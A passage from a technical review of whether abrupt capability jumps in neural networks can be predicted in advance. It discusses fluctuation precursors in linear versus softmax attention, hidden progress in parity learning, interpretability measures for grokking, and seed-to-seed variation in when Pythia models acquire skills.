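They argue that the type of transition determines whether a warning is possible. Before a second-order transition, the action becomes flat around its minimum, so the order parameter fluctuates more and more. In a first-order transition, the best solution jumps while the old minimum is still stable. They conclude that softmax attention gives no precursor signal and that the onset of copying is "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities". In their appendix, however, they claim only that there need not be a smooth precursor in the order parameter.

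Their own actions support a difference of degree between linear and softmax attention. The variance of the fluctuations is inversely proportional to the curvature of the action at its minimum. With linear attention, the variance of the pooling strength should be about 4 times its initial value at 20 training sequences and 12 times at 22, and it diverges at the transition near 23. With softmax attention, the variance of the copy head's score gap also grows, to 1.3 times its 100-sequence value at 200 sequences and 2.5 times at 275, just before the best pattern jumps. It diverges only at about 297, where the old minimum disappears.

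The fluctuations before the softmax jump give only a weak warning, and they peak at the wrong number of sequences. The warning would be more useful for a network that stays in the old minimum until that minimum vanishes, because the fluctuations would then peak at the right number. Linear attention gives a stronger signal, but it marks the start of pooling, and copying develops later through a gradual crossover.

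A few networks that copy early could be another warning sign, but they would be extremely rare. At 274 sequences, two short of the point where the minima are equally deep, the odds against a network copying are about 8,000 to 1 with the experiments' settings. Rubin and colleagues are more hopeful about their own networks and suggest looking for neurons with unusual weights as a sign that grokking is near. A layer with hundreds of neurons gives hundreds of chances to see a rare one, whereas Lavie and colleagues' network has a single head.

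Using fluctuations as a warning would also require sampling many sets of weights, or training many networks, for each amount of data. Lavie and colleagues know of one work that uses such fluctuations, Hennick and Corlouer's *From density matrices to phase transitions in deep learning* (2026), which is about spectral early warnings.

Theory can still predict a jump that is unpredictable in this sense. Lavie and colleagues' formula gives the critical number of sequences based on sequence length, vocabulary and noise. Aoyama and colleagues' equation uses batch and context size to estimate when induction heads will form. Both methods require someone to have already studied the same capability.

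### Warning within a training run

The claim that softmax attention gives no precursor is based on comparing networks trained on different amounts of data. It doesn't rule out a warning during a single run, where the weights have to pass through intermediate values to reach the final solution.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues studied this in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), using a task that gives almost no partial credit. The input is a list of $n$ random values, each +1 or −1, and the correct label is the product of $k$ of them. The product of any other set of values is uncorrelated with the label, even if only one value in the set is wrong. Many kinds of network, trained on new examples at every step, stayed near chance for a long time and then learned the task quickly.

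Chance discoveries do not explain this. In a million trials, no network succeeded near the start, as some should have if training were a random search. Barak and colleagues showed that, for some starting weights, the average gradient is already slightly different for the relevant inputs, so training can amplify them steadily. In an idealized network that multiplies $k$ weighted sums, each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights. If $k=3$ and all weights start at 1, then

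$$\dot w=w^2,\qquad w=\frac{1}{1-t}$$

where $t=1$ is the moment the network solves the task. The relevant weights have doubled by halfway and grown tenfold at 90% of the time. But with many inputs, the irrelevant ones drown out this growth, and the error stays near 50% for almost the whole run.

The largest distance $\rho$ that any weight has moved from its starting value can reveal the growth without identifying the relevant inputs. In the idealized network, $1/(1+\rho)$ equals $1-t$, so it falls in a straight line and reaches zero exactly when the network succeeds. Two early measurements would be enough to forecast the jump. In ordinary networks, Barak and colleagues found that $\rho$ also grew during the plateau and behaved differently when the labels were pure noise. Measuring $\rho$ shows that the network is learning something, but not what it is learning, and random variation between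 batches would make a precise forecast harder.

Other measures require more knowledge of the solution.

| Measure | What researchers must know in advance |
|---|---|
| Restricted and excluded loss in modular addition | The frequencies the finished network uses |
| Share of attention on the correct positions | The correct attention pattern |
| Fourier patterns in the weights | The type of solution |
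| Repeated outputs and nearly parallel vectors | Nothing about the solution |
| Largest movement of any weight | Nothing about the solution |

Measures that depend on a particular circuit are good for explaining a jump after it happens. The key frequencies in modular addition differ between random seeds, so Nanda and colleagues could identify them only from a finished network. They mention a version that checks all 56 possible frequencies, but it still assumes the network will use the same frequency-based algorithm. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that even closely related tasks need different measures. The dominance of a few frequencies tracked grokking in addition, while a bias towards either sines or cosines tracked it in multiplication.

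Induction heads are easier to monitor because researchers already know what to look for. The test with repeated random tokens works on any model and can be run before training finishes. It would not help with a capability whose circuit nobody has identified.

General measures avoid that problem but give less information about what the model is about to learn. In Gopalani and Hu's experiments, the model's repeated outputs become rarer before the loss drops, but this would look much the same for many skills. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) follows the gap between singular values of a matrix computed during training. In a 51-million-parameter model trained on simple stories, the gap rose, levelled off and collapsed. The main shift coincided with the loss plateau, which doesn't show that the gap could have given advance warning. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures also cannot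 predict when a transition will happen.

### The same skill at different times

Timing is also hard to predict because it varies between otherwise similar runs. Baherwani and colleagues studied Pythia language models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds per size. Each run had 154 checkpoints, spaced 1,000 steps apart for most of training. They tested each skill with one prompt and looked for the first checkpoint at which the model's top prediction was the correct next token.

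All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million could repeat part of a string by the end of training, but some smaller models never learned to. The successful models learned at widely different steps, though larger ones learned earlier on average. Testing with a single prompt can exaggerate this variation, but the general findings also held with several prompts. Because the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, the results are better evidence of variation in timing than of how sudden each change was.

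Baherwani and colleagues also tested what was missing just before a skill appeared. They took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first successful checkpoint and inserted them into the previous one. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier model could already use the right attention patterns but did not yet produce them. The test needs patterns from after the skill appears, so it can't provide a warning during a new run.

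Baherwani and colleagues' evidence that the order of learning varies comes from a smaller experiment. A one-layer transformer with eight heads had to compute 16 output bits, each determined by three of 16 input bits. The loss fell in sudden drops, one for each output bit, and different seeds learned the bits in different orders and at different times. When the researchers biased attention towards the correct inputs, the network learned the whole task smoothly and almost immediately.

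A forecast based on one run therefore can't precisely predict when another will succeed, even if the model and data are the same. The variation may still be partly predictable. In Barak and colleagues' experiments, runs that began with the same weights but saw different examples succeeded at similar times, so the starting weights largely determined how long the plateau lasted.
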